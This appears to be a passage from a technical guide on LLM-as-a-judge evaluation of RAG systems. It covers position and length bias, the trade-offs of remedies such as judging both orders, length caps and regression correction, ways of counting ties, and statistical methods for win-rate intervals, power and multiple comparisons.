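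The same pattern appears in Brocai and Becker's school texts, even with more consistent judges than Gemma-3-4B. When the order changed, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and on 96% of the furthest quarter. For Gemma-3-12B the figures were 57% and 96%.

In the simple model, *b* is larger for close competitors. Even with a random order, position bias therefore shrinks the gaps between neighbours in a ranking much more than the gap between top and bottom. The difference between close and distant pairs also matters when choosing a judge. Across twelve combinations of judge and dataset, Brocai and Becker found that the accuracy of the final ranking had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on the furthest pairs and 0.56 with consistency on all pairs. The second correlation was too weak to be statistically significant with so few combinations.

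The model describes the totals better than it describes single comparisons. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiment plans from published machine-learning papers, planted one flaw in a copy of each, typically changing 2% of the text, and asked judges which plan was sounder. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one of the two orders on 47% of the 1,858 pairs. Another model checked the reasoning behind the correct verdicts in these cases and found that Opus 4.6 had correctly identified the planted flaw 92% of the time, which it would not have done if it had simply picked the first plan. In one example, a judge criticised a rule on excluding failed runs when the plans came in one order and praised the same rule when they came in the other. The order seems to have changed how much weight the judge gave to a flaw more than whether it noticed the flaw.

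A judge can favour either the first or the second position. When GPT-5.4-mini's two verdicts conflicted in Brocai and Becker's experiments, it chose the first text 97% of the time on school texts but 3% of the time on student essays. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that on news summaries Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders once. An evaluator therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and use that measurement to correct its verdicts on another.

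### Rates for recent judges

Small models have some of the highest inconsistency rates. In a separate check on 1,120 pairs, Feng and colleagues measured rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B. These figures are a poor guide to the strongest judges of late 2026, which usually do much better.

The lowest rates of changed verdicts come from pairs in which one answer is known to be better. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) showed each judge 1,850 such pairs in both orders. JEV, a cheap judge that returns only a verdict and its probability, changed its verdict on 95 of them, or about 5%. GPT-6 Astra was the most stable judge in the study, so its rate must have been lower.

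Swapping the order changes more verdicts where quality is harder to judge. *CodeHOI* (2026) used four judges, including Claude Opus 5.5, to compare computer-generated scenes of hands handling objects. Swapping the order changed between 11.7% and 20.0% of each judge's verdicts, and Opus 5.5 had the highest rate.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on texts of several thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The table shows how much the rate varies between judges on the same task and between tasks for the same judge.

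| Judge | What it compared | Study | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Chatbot answers | Han and Kim | 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Chatbot answers | Han and Kim | 12.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Chatbot answers | Han and Kim | 21.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Computer-generated scenes | *CodeHOI* | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nearly identical experiment plans | Ebadian and colleagues | 13.9% |
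| GPT-5.5 | Nearly identical experiment plans | Ebadian and colleagues | 14.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nearly identical experiment plans | Ebadian and colleagues | 23.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Long creative writing; medical reviews | Chen, Dong and colleagues | 10.6%; 23.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Long creative writing; medical reviews | Chen, Dong and colleagues | 46.0%; 55.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Long creative writing; medical reviews | Chen, Dong and colleagues | 78.7%; 48.9% |

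The pairs of experiment plans are a hard test because Ebadian and colleagues removed those that some models had solved in both orders. Claude Opus 5 was one of the two most accurate judges on the remaining pairs, but its published accuracies imply that between 16% and 20% of its verdicts changed when the order was reversed.

Length alone probably doesn't explain the high rates on long texts. Without a reference or a list of criteria, no judge agreed with the human labels on more than 64% of the creative pairs or 57% of the medical ones, where guessing would give about 50%. When a judge can hardly distinguish the better text from the worse one, the order has more influence on the verdict.

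Even a low rate of changed verdicts matters if the order is fixed. Opus 5.5's rate on chatbot answers would imply a *b* of about 0.1 if position caused every change. At that value, a system that the judge prefers 55% of the time wins only 49.5% of comparisons when its answer is always shown second. With a random order, the same bias increases the number of questions needed by only about a quarter, so randomising removes most of the problem for the best current judges, at least on tasks like these. None of these measurements used RAG answers, so a team that compares RAG systems should swap the order on a sample of its own pairs.

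### Three remedies and what they cost

To counter order effects, an evaluator can choose the order at random for each question, which takes one LLM call per comparison. The evaluator can instead have the LLM judge both orders, which takes two calls, and either treat disagreements as ties or average the two verdicts.

Recording a tie when the two orders disagree gives the same result as averaging their scores if the judge always names a winner and ties count as half wins, because one win and one loss average to a half. The two methods differ when the judge can declare a tie or state a probability. If it prefers A in one order and calls a tie in the other, Han and Kim record a tie, worth 0.5 to A, while averaging gives A 0.75. Averaging also preserves the difference between a narrow and a confident preference, so it suits judges that return probabilities.

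In the simple model, adding a second call with the answers swapped gives a less noisy result than one call in random order, because the position effect cancels within each question. This assumes that the judge's preference on content is the same in both calls, so that only position can change its verdict. With *b* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.55, A wins both orders on 38.5% of questions, B wins both on 31.5%, and the judge contradicts itself on 30%. Counting these contradictions as half wins gives A 53.5%, the same as a random order.

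| Remedy | Calls per question | Questions for an 80% chance of detecting A's lead | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| Both orders, disagreements as half wins | 2 | about 1,100 | about 2,200 |

If questions are easy to obtain, an evaluator learns more from each call by using a new question and randomizing the order of the two answers. Judging both orders is more informative per question, which matters when the number of questions is fixed, as it often is when staff have to write them. It also shows how often the verdict changes when the answers are swapped, which can't be measured by judging each question in only one order.

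A second call to judge each pair in the other order is often affordable. Li and colleagues put the price of GPT-6 Astra with little reasoning at about $12 per 1,000 judgments. At that price, the 3,000 judgments in Infineon's round robin would cost about $37 in one order and $73 in both, though prompts that include retrieved passages would cost more. An evaluator may also be able to skip the second call when the first verdict is confident, since only 3 of JEV's 95 changed verdicts came with a probability of 0.9 or more.

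Treating a contradiction as a tie assumes that the judge has no useful preference on that pair. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) provides only limited evidence for this. On pairs where the verdict changed with the order, the first verdict of each of four judges was correct 47% to 51% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% on the other pairs. The figures near 50% are not very informative, because a judge that picks opposite answers in the two orders must be right once and wrong once, so its accuracy over both orders is always 50%. The figures for the other pairs are more useful. Even when the verdict stayed the same in both orders, it was wrong on about a third of pairs.

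Other changes to the procedure reduce order effects without removing them. When Feng and colleagues had judges write a list of criteria once per question and apply it to every pair of answers, inconsistency fell by 16%. More reasoning also made GPT-OSS-120B more consistent in their tests, but Chen, Dong and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B was less consistent with reasoning switched on.

Pointwise scoring avoids the problem of which answer comes first, but Ebadian and colleagues found that judges were 4 to 19 percentage points less accurate when they scored each plan alone. The order in which the prompt lists the possible scores can also affect the result. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that rearranging the scores changed the top-ranked answer on 15% to 41% of prompts. Averaging over about three random arrangements gave most of the available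 improvement.

### How ties change the reported win rate

Judging each pair in both orders can produce many ties, even when the judges almost never declare one. Han and Kim's prompt allowed ties, but each of the five judges declared a tie in both orders on about 1% of comparisons or fewer. Final ties ranged from 11.6% of comparisons for Claude Opus 5.5 to 22.1% for GPT-6 Luna, and nearly all of them came from verdicts that changed with the order.

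Comparisons of RAG answers can produce many more verdicts that change with the order. *WARP* (Thakur, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of choosing passages so that an answer reflects the full range of reviewers' opinions. Five judges compared each method's answers with those from ordinary retrieval on 156 questions, in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie.

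| Judge | Ties with 5 passages | Ties with 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Pro | 79% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63% | 71% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46% | 46% |

All five judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well produce fewer ties. The answers were also hard to tell apart, because the compared systems differed only in their choice of passages. With ten passages, the differences between the systems tended to shrink, which probably explains why four of the five judges produced more ties.

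With this many ties, how an evaluator counts them can change both the win rate and the ranking. The WARP study combined the five judges by majority vote, so a method needed at least three judges' votes to win a question. The next table shows four of its methods with five passages, scored in three ways from the same verdicts.

| Method | Wins–losses–ties | Ties discarded | Ties as half wins | Ties as non-wins |
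|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPP | 54–7–95 | 89% | 65% | 35% |
| W₁ Minimizer | 51–8–97 | 86% | 64% | 33% |
| MMR | 39–8–109 | 83% | 60% | 25% |
| WassRank OT | 66–28–62 | 70% | 62% | 42% |

WassRank OT ranks last of the four when ties are left out, third when they count as half wins, and first when only outright wins count. It had the most wins but also by far the most losses. The study's abstract gives the 86% for W₁ Minimizer and says it refers to decided comparisons. That figure is based on 59 of the 156 questions.

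Discarding ties gives the same result as an unbiased judge only if the verdict changes with answer order equally often on all kinds of questions. The simple model assumes this, so A's share of the decided questions is 38.5/70, exactly the 55% that an unbiased judge would give. In practice, these changes are concentrated where the two answers are close, so discarding ties removes questions on which the systems are nearly equal and exaggerates the winner's lead. Counting ties as half wins understates the lead when position bias hides a real preference. Publishing wins, losses and ties separately lets readers calculate all three versions.

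## How answer length enters the verdict

Length bias is a judge's tendency to prefer an answer for its length, apart from what the extra text contributes. In the ferry example, the long answer has 41 words and the short one has 17. Eight of the 41 words report the restriction at 8 a.m., which is useful, and twelve make the unsupported claim that the ticket office lends bags. A judge that prefers the long answer may be responding to the restriction, the unsupported claim or the amount of text.

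In open chat, much of the difference in answer length is a matter of style. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible. Against the model's ordinary answers, the concise answers won 22.9% of comparisons and the detailed ones won 64.3%.

Style explains much less when competing RAG systems differ only in what they retrieve. Chacón Sartori and García gave every system the same model, prompt and amount of evidence, and they attribute the remaining systematic differences in length to the content of the selected passages. In one of their logged examples, the winning answer was better partly because it covered both methods the question asked about, while the losing system had found evidence on only one.

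### Merit and bias both pass through length

Two causal paths lead from a system to a favourable verdict, and useful facts affect both.

```
better evidence --> more useful facts --> judge prefers the answer   (merit)
                           |
                           v
padding ----------> longer answer ------> judge prefers the answer   (bias)
```

Better evidence produces better answers. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, gave small language models up to five documents that each supported the answer to a factual question. Adding copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve correctness, but adding documents of different kinds, such as a news report and a blog post, improved it by 17% to 47%.

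A judge's length bias is hard to separate from its preference for useful facts, because facts take up space. Suppose the log-odds that a judge prefers an answer rise by 0.2 for each extra useful fact and by another 0.2 for each extra 40 words, whatever the words contain. Suppose also that system A's better evidence adds one useful fact for every extra 40 words. On a question where A has one more fact, its log-odds of winning are 0.4, a probability of 60%. A judge without length bias would prefer A 55% of the time.

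An evaluator who sees only verdicts and lengths finds that 40 extra words are associated with a rise of 0.4, and that A has no advantage when the lengths are equal. Correcting for length therefore gives A a win rate of 50%, which removes the effects of both the judge's length bias and A's real merit. The data would be the same if A's extra words were padding and the judge had twice the length bias.

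| What the 40 extra words contain | Observed win rate | Without length bias | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| One useful fact | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| Padding | 60% | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator who has only verdicts and lengths cannot distinguish these two cases. The evaluator also has to measure what the extra words contain, or run an experiment that changes the length but not the content.

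*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) concludes that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. However, it measures information by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the question. An invented detail, such as a ticket-office service that doesn't exist, is also unpredictable, so a high score doesn't mean that the information is correct or useful.

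### Adding words without adding information

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand 50 short answers to general questions without adding new facts, which raised their average length from 64 words to 178. Another 25 pairs, each containing a full answer and the same answer cut to about 40% of its length, tested whether judges recognise real completeness.

The study reports a bias score, the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. The table shows this score as a win rate for the longer answer, counting ties as half wins, so an unbiased judge would give 50%.

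| Judge | Longer answer's win rate, plain prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | With reasoning and criteria, both orders | Preferred the full answer to the cut one, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 73% | 78% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 70% | 66% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 66% | 68% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 63% | 64% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 53% | 57% | 100% |

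All five judges usually recognised the complete answer, but three of them also rewarded elaboration. With only 50 pairs, the results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 under the plain prompt may not differ from an even split. The test is also flawed because in 16 of the 50 pairs the intended expansion came out shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so the answer treated as longer was the original. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models may behave differently.

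Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2025) report the closest test on RAG answers in *How Significant Are the Real Performance Gains?*. They ran LightRAG, which retrieves from a network of entities and their relations, twice on the same questions and had a judge compare the two sets of answers. After they removed position bias, a length difference of only 25 tokens, in answers of about 200 tokens, produced a gap of more than 50 percentage points between the win rates. Without ties, that would mean more than 75% against less than 25%. They also observed that meaningless extra tokens may improve an answer's chances of winning. Their main experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, which is now an old and weak model. The core content of the two runs was similar but not identical, so some of the longer answers may have been slightly better.

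Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias on MT-Bench. The highest bias score among their 21 judges was 0.010, for GPT-4o-mini. They warn against generalising from this result, which rests on one prompt and one way of measuring length differences. The two findings may also be compatible. Two runs of one RAG system produce answers of nearly equal quality, so even a weak preference for length can decide the verdict. In most comparisons between different chatbots, a difference in quality probably outweighs that preference.

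*AudioJudge* (2025) reports that all its judges preferred the longer of two spoken responses that people had rated as equal. The ranking of systems still correlated above 0.9 with the reference ranking, because the bias mattered mainly for close pairs and didn't favour particular systems. In RAG comparisons, it often does favour particular systems. According to Zeng and colleagues, LightRAG usually writes longer answers than plain vector retrieval, so a bias toward length helps it across many questions.

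*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias using pairs in which the better answer is already known. The measure is the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better minus its accuracy when the shorter one is better. If the two sets of pairs are equally difficult, a judge that follows content alone should do equally well on both. The measure suits RAG because it doesn't penalise a judge for preferring longer answers when they are better, but somebody has to label the better answers first.

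People also tend to prefer longer answers, so agreement with human votes cannot show that a judge is free of length bias. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests spoken dialogue, the preference for length was 12.9% for people and 17.3% for LLM judges. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 human votes on chatbots that search the web, and added a length term to the Bradley–Terry model. The term's coefficient was 0.334, which means that if two answers were otherwise equal, one that was longer by one unit on the study's normalised scale would be expected to win 58% of votes. When users wanted to look up a single fact, the coefficient was 0.156, which corresponds to 54% of votes. These are correlations, and some of the longer answers will have won because they contained more information.

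### Instructions, caps and rewritten answers

The easiest remedy is to instruct the judge to ignore length. RAGElo's prompt does so, although most of its criteria favour answers that contain more. Soumik's results suggest that more elaborate prompts can increase the preference for length. Adding reasoning and a list of criteria, including completeness, raised the longer answer's win rate for four of the five judges. The same change raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, so a prompt that improves agreement with human votes can also increase length bias. None of the prompts reduced length bias for every judge.

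A cap on answer length limits how much a system can gain by writing more. It is easy to apply and treats every system alike, but answers below the cap can still differ in length. Chacón Sartori and García capped answers at 300 tokens, and the two answers in about half of their pairs still differed by more than 200 characters. A tight cap can also exclude useful content, since a system that has found six relevant facts may have room for only four. An evaluator should choose a cap that suits the product, such as the space available on a help page, and tell the answering model about it so that the model can plan its answer instead of being cut off.

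Zeng and colleagues equalise lengths after the systems have answered. They have the system with the shorter answer write a new one from the same retrieved material, aiming for the longer answer's length. If the two still differ by more than ten words after several attempts, a language model adds text to the shorter answer without changing its meaning. This succeeds for 85% of pairs, and they discard the rest.

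LightRAG's apparent advantage disappeared when Zeng and colleagues lengthened the concise system's answers and made several other changes to the evaluation. LightRAG's developers had reported that it won 66.7% of comparisons with plain retrieval on a set of agricultural textbooks, whereas Zeng and colleagues measured 39.1% and found plain retrieval ahead. Because Zeng and colleagues also changed the questions, judged each pair in both orders, allowed ties and replaced direct choices with scores, the result does not show how much of the advantage came from length. Their method also evaluates a longer answer that the concise system would never have given a user, and the forced additions may make that answer worse.

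The 2024 study of conditional entropy proposed a less intrusive version, AdapAlpaca, which leaves the system's answer unchanged and compares it with a reference answer of similar length. This works with a fixed baseline if the evaluator can prepare baseline answers of several lengths. It's harder to apply in a round robin, where both answers come from competing systems.

### Comparing only answers of similar length

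An evaluator can also leave the answers unchanged and count only pairs of about equal length. Chacón Sartori and García did this when comparing GADMEC with a greedy baseline. GADMEC uses an evolutionary search to choose passages that cover different parts of a question, while the baseline takes the passages most similar to the question until it reaches the evidence limit. Both methods chose from the same 100 candidate passages and had the same limits of 2,000 tokens for evidence and 300 tokens for answers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the answers and Claude Opus 4.7 judged them, on 200 questions in computer science and 200 in materials science.

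Before the judging began, the researchers committed to a check on pairs of answers whose lengths differ by no more than 200 characters. They added the other limits in the table later. All win rates exclude ties.

| Largest allowed difference in length | GADMEC's win rate, computer science | GADMEC's win rate, materials science |
|---|---|---|
| 50 characters | 44.8% | 54.8% |
| 100 characters | 50.9% | 58.7% |
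| 200 characters | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| 400 characters | 53.3% | 56.3% |
| No limit | 57.4% | 58.9% |

In computer science, GADMEC's lead vanishes when the two answers are of similar length. Length bias would produce this result, but so would a preference for GADMEC's answers because they have better content. If GADMEC does better by finding evidence on more parts of a question, its answers will be longer on the questions where it succeeds. Matching on length then removes those questions and keeps the ones where both methods found about the same amount of evidence.

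The subsets are also too small to establish that the win rate fell. Each 200-character subset contains roughly 100 questions, and the 95% interval runs from 39.8% to 60.4% in computer science and from 46.4% to 65.2% in materials science. Both intervals include 50% as well as the field's original win rate, which was 57.4% in computer science and 58.9% in materials science. The steadier figures in materials science may mean that GADMEC's advantage depends less on length there, but Chacón Sartori and García treat this difference between the fields as something to test in later work, and the wide intervals support their caution. The length analysis was a secondary check, and the study's main tests used all the questions.

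The published figures imply that in computer science GADMEC won about 65% of the answer pairs that differed in length by more than 200 characters, 15 points more than in the matched pairs. The standard error of that difference is about 7 points, and larger if questions on the same topic tend to have the same winner. GADMEC's lead in computer science therefore probably depends on differences in length, though these figures can't show whether the extra text made the answers better. In materials science, GADMEC won 62.2% of the unmatched pairs and 56.1% of the matched pairs, a difference well within noise.

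Matching within 200 characters doesn't entirely remove length bias either. Two hundred characters of English are about 50 tokens, twice the gap that produced such lopsided results for Zeng and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.7 may be much less sensitive to length than their judge, but the study didn't test this. In the matched materials-science pairs, GADMEC's answer was longer in 63 cases and the baseline's in 44. A narrower limit would balance the lengths better but leave even fewer questions.

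### Correcting for length with a regression

Regression uses all the pairs and estimates what the win rate would have been at equal length. Dubois and colleagues developed the best-known version for AlpacaEval, where every model *m* meets the same baseline *b*. For an instruction *x* and answers *z*ₘ and *z*_b, they model the judge's preference as

P(*m* wins on *x*) = logistic( *θ*ₘ − *θ*_b + *φ* × tanh( (len(*z*ₘ) − len(*z*_b)) / *s* ) + (*ψ*ₘ − *ψ*_b) × *γ*ₓ ),

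where logistic(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*)). The difference *θ*ₘ − *θ*_b is the model's general advantage over the baseline. The coefficient *φ* measures how strongly the verdicts depend on length, and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences in length. The tanh function levels off, so going from 500 extra words to 600 matters less than going from none to 100. Finally, *γ*ₓ describes how difficult the instruction is for the baseline, and the *ψ* terms allow this to affect models differently.

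After fitting the model to the verdicts, they delete the length term and average over all instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of logistic( *θ*ₘ − *θ*_b + (*ψ*ₘ − *ψ*_b) × *γ*ₓ ).

The length correction made it much harder to raise an AlpacaEval score by writing longer answers. GPT-4 Turbo's corrected win rate ranged only from 41.9% when its answers were concise to 51.6% when they were detailed. AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the improvement was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). Xu and colleagues also found closer agreement with the human ranking after this correction.

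The formula assumes that length has the same kind of effect on every instruction and that this effect adds to the others. A more serious assumption for RAG is that any advantage associated with length is unwanted. Dubois and colleagues describe the comparison at equal length as a simplifying assumption. It is reasonable when a prompt can make any model wordier, but if an answer is longer because it contains more evidence, deleting the length term removes credit for that evidence, as in the invented example above. Miroyan and colleagues found a difference between fact lookups and other requests, which also suggests that one coefficient may correct too much on some kinds of question and too little on others.

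A length correction also creates a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length, although the actual win rate was 3.7%. Restricting the size of the length coefficient *φ* reduced the prediction to 12.2%.

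Later work has applied the idea of a length term in other settings. The Bradley–Terry version in *Search Arena* suits a round robin because it needs no fixed baseline. Most earlier corrections treat one judge in isolation, so *CARE* (2026) combines several judges and adjusts for confounders that affect their scores. If every judge on a panel favours long answers, a simple majority vote will too.

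*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* shows how much a length correction can change a result on RAG answers. For 50 questions, the study held the retrieved passages and the language model fixed and varied only the requested length. GPT-5.1 gave the answers pointwise scores for faithfulness, the extent to which the passages support an answer's claims.

| Requested style | Average length in tokens | Faithfulness | Faithfulness corrected for length |
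|---|---|---|---|
| One short sentence | 40 | 0.823 | 0.714 |
| No instruction on length | 62 | 0.862 | 0.791 |
| Detailed | 249 | 0.644 | 0.824 |

The correction moves the detailed answers from last place to first. The study's explanation is that short answers contain fewer claims that could fail the check. But faithfulness depends on the share of claims that are supported, which need not fall as an answer gets longer. If a language model adds unsupported material when asked for detail, readers will encounter it, and the correction hides a real fault. Correcting for length can also hide a system's merit in a pairwise ranking.

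Publishing the raw and length-controlled win rates together, with each system's average answer length, shows how much controlling for length changes the result. If the judge favours longer answers and the extra text is useful on the whole, the raw figure overstates the lead of the system with longer answers and the controlled figure understates it, so the true value lies between them. An evaluator can test whether the judge favours length by padding a sample of that system's answers without adding facts and counting how often the judge prefers the padded version. Judging whether the extra text is useful requires checking what it contains.

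## How many questions and judges a ranking needs

Even if a judge has no preference for position or length, win rates depend on which questions the evaluator used. Another sample of questions from the same users would give somewhat different win rates. A ranking is more stable when the gaps between systems are large compared with this variation.

### An interval for one win rate

Suppose two systems are compared on *n* questions drawn at random from those users might ask, with no ties, and one system wins a share *p* of them. The standard error of *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. If the system wins 55% of 200 questions, the standard error is 3.5 points and the interval runs from 48% to 62%. Because the interval includes 50%, the system may be no better than its rival.

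This formula works badly on small sets. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue against it for fewer than a few hundred questions. For a system that wins 18 of 20, it gives an interval from 77% to an impossible 103%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

For 18 wins in 20, this method gives an interval of 70% to 97%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many methods in simulations and recommends this one for yes-or-no outcomes on 15 to 100 items. The bootstrap, a common alternative, repeatedly samples questions from the existing set, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the results. In Arawjo's simulations, most bootstrap intervals were too narrow at these sizes.

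A small set of questions is more reliable for identifying the worst system than the best. Arawjo scored eight prompts against known answers on 120 support tickets, then drew smaller samples of those tickets. The top scorer on 20 tickets was an inferior prompt 43% of the time. With 80 tickets, a cautious analysis ruled out the worst prompt in 97% of samples.

### Separating 55% from 50%

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the two systems were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A two-sided test counts extreme results in both directions, while a one-sided test counts only those in the direction predicted beforehand, which halves the p-value here.

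An observed win rate of 55% becomes significant (two-sided) at about 380 questions. But a system whose true win rate is 55% will score below 55% in about half of all samples, so 380 questions would detect its lead only about half the time. For an 80% chance, the evaluator needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / (*p* − 0.5)².

This is a special case of a formula given by Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

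| True win rate | Questions for an 80% chance of detecting the lead |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 65% | 80 |
| 70% | 40 |

Infineon's 200 questions were therefore enough to detect a true win rate of 60% fairly reliably, but they would detect one of 55% less than a third of the time.

### When the simple calculation is overconfident

These figures assume one comparison, no ties and unrelated questions. Comparisons of RAG systems rarely meet all three conditions.

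Excluding ties reduces the number of questions behind a win rate. In the WARP study, W₁ Minimizer's 86% rests on only 59 decided questions, so its Wilson interval runs from 75% to 93%. Using all 156 questions as the sample size would wrongly narrow the interval to 80% to 91%. If ties count as half wins, evaluators should calculate the standard error from the actual scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives 64% ± 4.3 points. The binomial formula would give ± 7.5 points, which is too wide.

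Repeated verdicts on the same question also make the sample look larger than it is. Judging 200 questions in both orders produces 400 verdicts but only 200 independent questions, so the evaluator should average each question's two verdicts before computing a standard error. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such analyses, warns that treating repeated samples as independent understates the standard error. The 3,000 judgments in Infineon's round robin likewise come from only 200 questions. To put an interval on a system's rank, an evaluator can resample whole questions, each with all 15 of its judgments, refit the Bradley–Terry model to every sample and record the system's rank each time.

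Testing many pairs produces false winners. Six systems make 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 54%. The tests in a round robin share answers, so the true figure differs, but the risk is still large. There are several corrections:

- Bonferroni's divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 15 tests it becomes 0.0033, and detecting a 55% win rate then takes about 1,400 questions instead of 780.
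- Holm's gives the same protection with slightly more power. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first failure.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false results among those declared significant.

Related questions often have the same winner, so each adds less information than an unrelated one would. With groups of *m* questions and a correlation *r* between outcomes in a group, *n* questions give about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. For example, 200 questions in groups of 20 with *r* = 0.1 are equivalent to about 69 independent questions. Miller found that accounting for groups tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, which is equivalent to having one-ninth as many questions. Infineon's questions may also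 be correlated, since language models wrote up to ten about each extract.

Accounting for groups can change which results are significant. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 66 pairs of language models on questions about Indian financial regulation. When the analysis resampled groups of connected documents instead of single questions, the number of significant differences fell from 36 to 29, with eight pairs losing significance and one gaining it.

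### Four planned comparisons in ten groups

Chacón Sartori and García tested GADMEC on questions grouped by combination of subfields. They chose ten combinations in each of two fields and generated 20 questions for each combination, typically asking how two approaches differ in some respect. Before judging began, they planned to compare GADMEC in each field with the greedy baseline and with maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which avoids passages similar to those it has already chosen. With these four tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/4 = 0.0125.

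A cluster bootstrap resamples whole groups. It draws ten groups with replacement, keeps all 20 questions in each, calculates the win rate and repeats this 10,000 times. If GADMEC wins mostly in a few groups, the win rate will vary widely with how often those groups are drawn. Ten groups are few for this method, so Chacón Sartori and García based their decisions on a variant, the wild cluster bootstrap. It keeps all ten groups and simulates the case of no difference by multiplying the groups' deviations by random weights, half of them negative.

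They also ran an exact sign-flip test, which needs no random draws. If two systems are equally good, a group in which A leads by 10 points could just as easily have had B leading by 10. The test therefore tries every combination of plus and minus signs on the groups' margins and counts how many give an average at least as large as the observed one.

Suppose four groups have 20 questions each, and A wins 14, 12, 11 and 9 of them. Its win rates are 70%, 60%, 55% and 45%, so its margins over 50% are +20, +10, +5 and −5 percentage points, which add up to 30. The four margins can take 2⁴ = 16 combinations of signs, and three of these add up to 30 or more.

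| Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +20 | +10 | +5 | +5 | 40 |
| +20 | +10 | +5 | −5 | 30 (observed) |
| +20 | +10 | −5 | +5 | 30 |

The one-sided p-value is 3/16, or 0.19. Three mirror-image combinations reach −30 or less, so the two-sided value is 6/16, or 0.38. A one-sided binomial test on the same 46 wins in 80 questions gives 0.11. Four groups are too few to produce a significant result at the 0.05 level, because even if A led in all of them, the one-sided value would be 1/16, or 0.06. A two-sided test needs at least six groups to get below 0.05 and eight to get below 0.0125. Ten groups give 1,024 combinations.

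The next table compares the published group-aware p-values with recalculated binomial p-values. The binomial values are calculated by multiplying each win rate by 200 questions and rounding to whole wins. The published rates exclude a few ties, which makes little difference.

| GADMEC against | Win rate | Binomial, one-sided | Binomial, two-sided | Wild cluster bootstrap | Exact sign-flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
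| Greedy, computer science | 57.4% | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.052 | 0.059 |
| Greedy, materials science | 58.9% | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.039 | 0.039 |
| MMR, computer science | 60.1% | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| MMR, materials science | 61.7% | below 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.023 |

Chacón Sartori and García write that all four results would be significant under a binomial test, while only one is significant under their group-aware test. The two counts use different thresholds.

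| Test | Significant at 0.05 | Significant at 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|
| Binomial, one-sided | 4 | 3 |
| Binomial, two-sided | 4 | 2 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 3 | 1 |
| Exact sign-flip | 3 | 1 |

At either threshold, switching from a two-sided binomial test to a group-aware one removes one result. The rest of the drop from four to one comes from the correction for multiple tests. Holm's method would keep one of the wild bootstrap results, and Benjamini–Hochberg would keep two.

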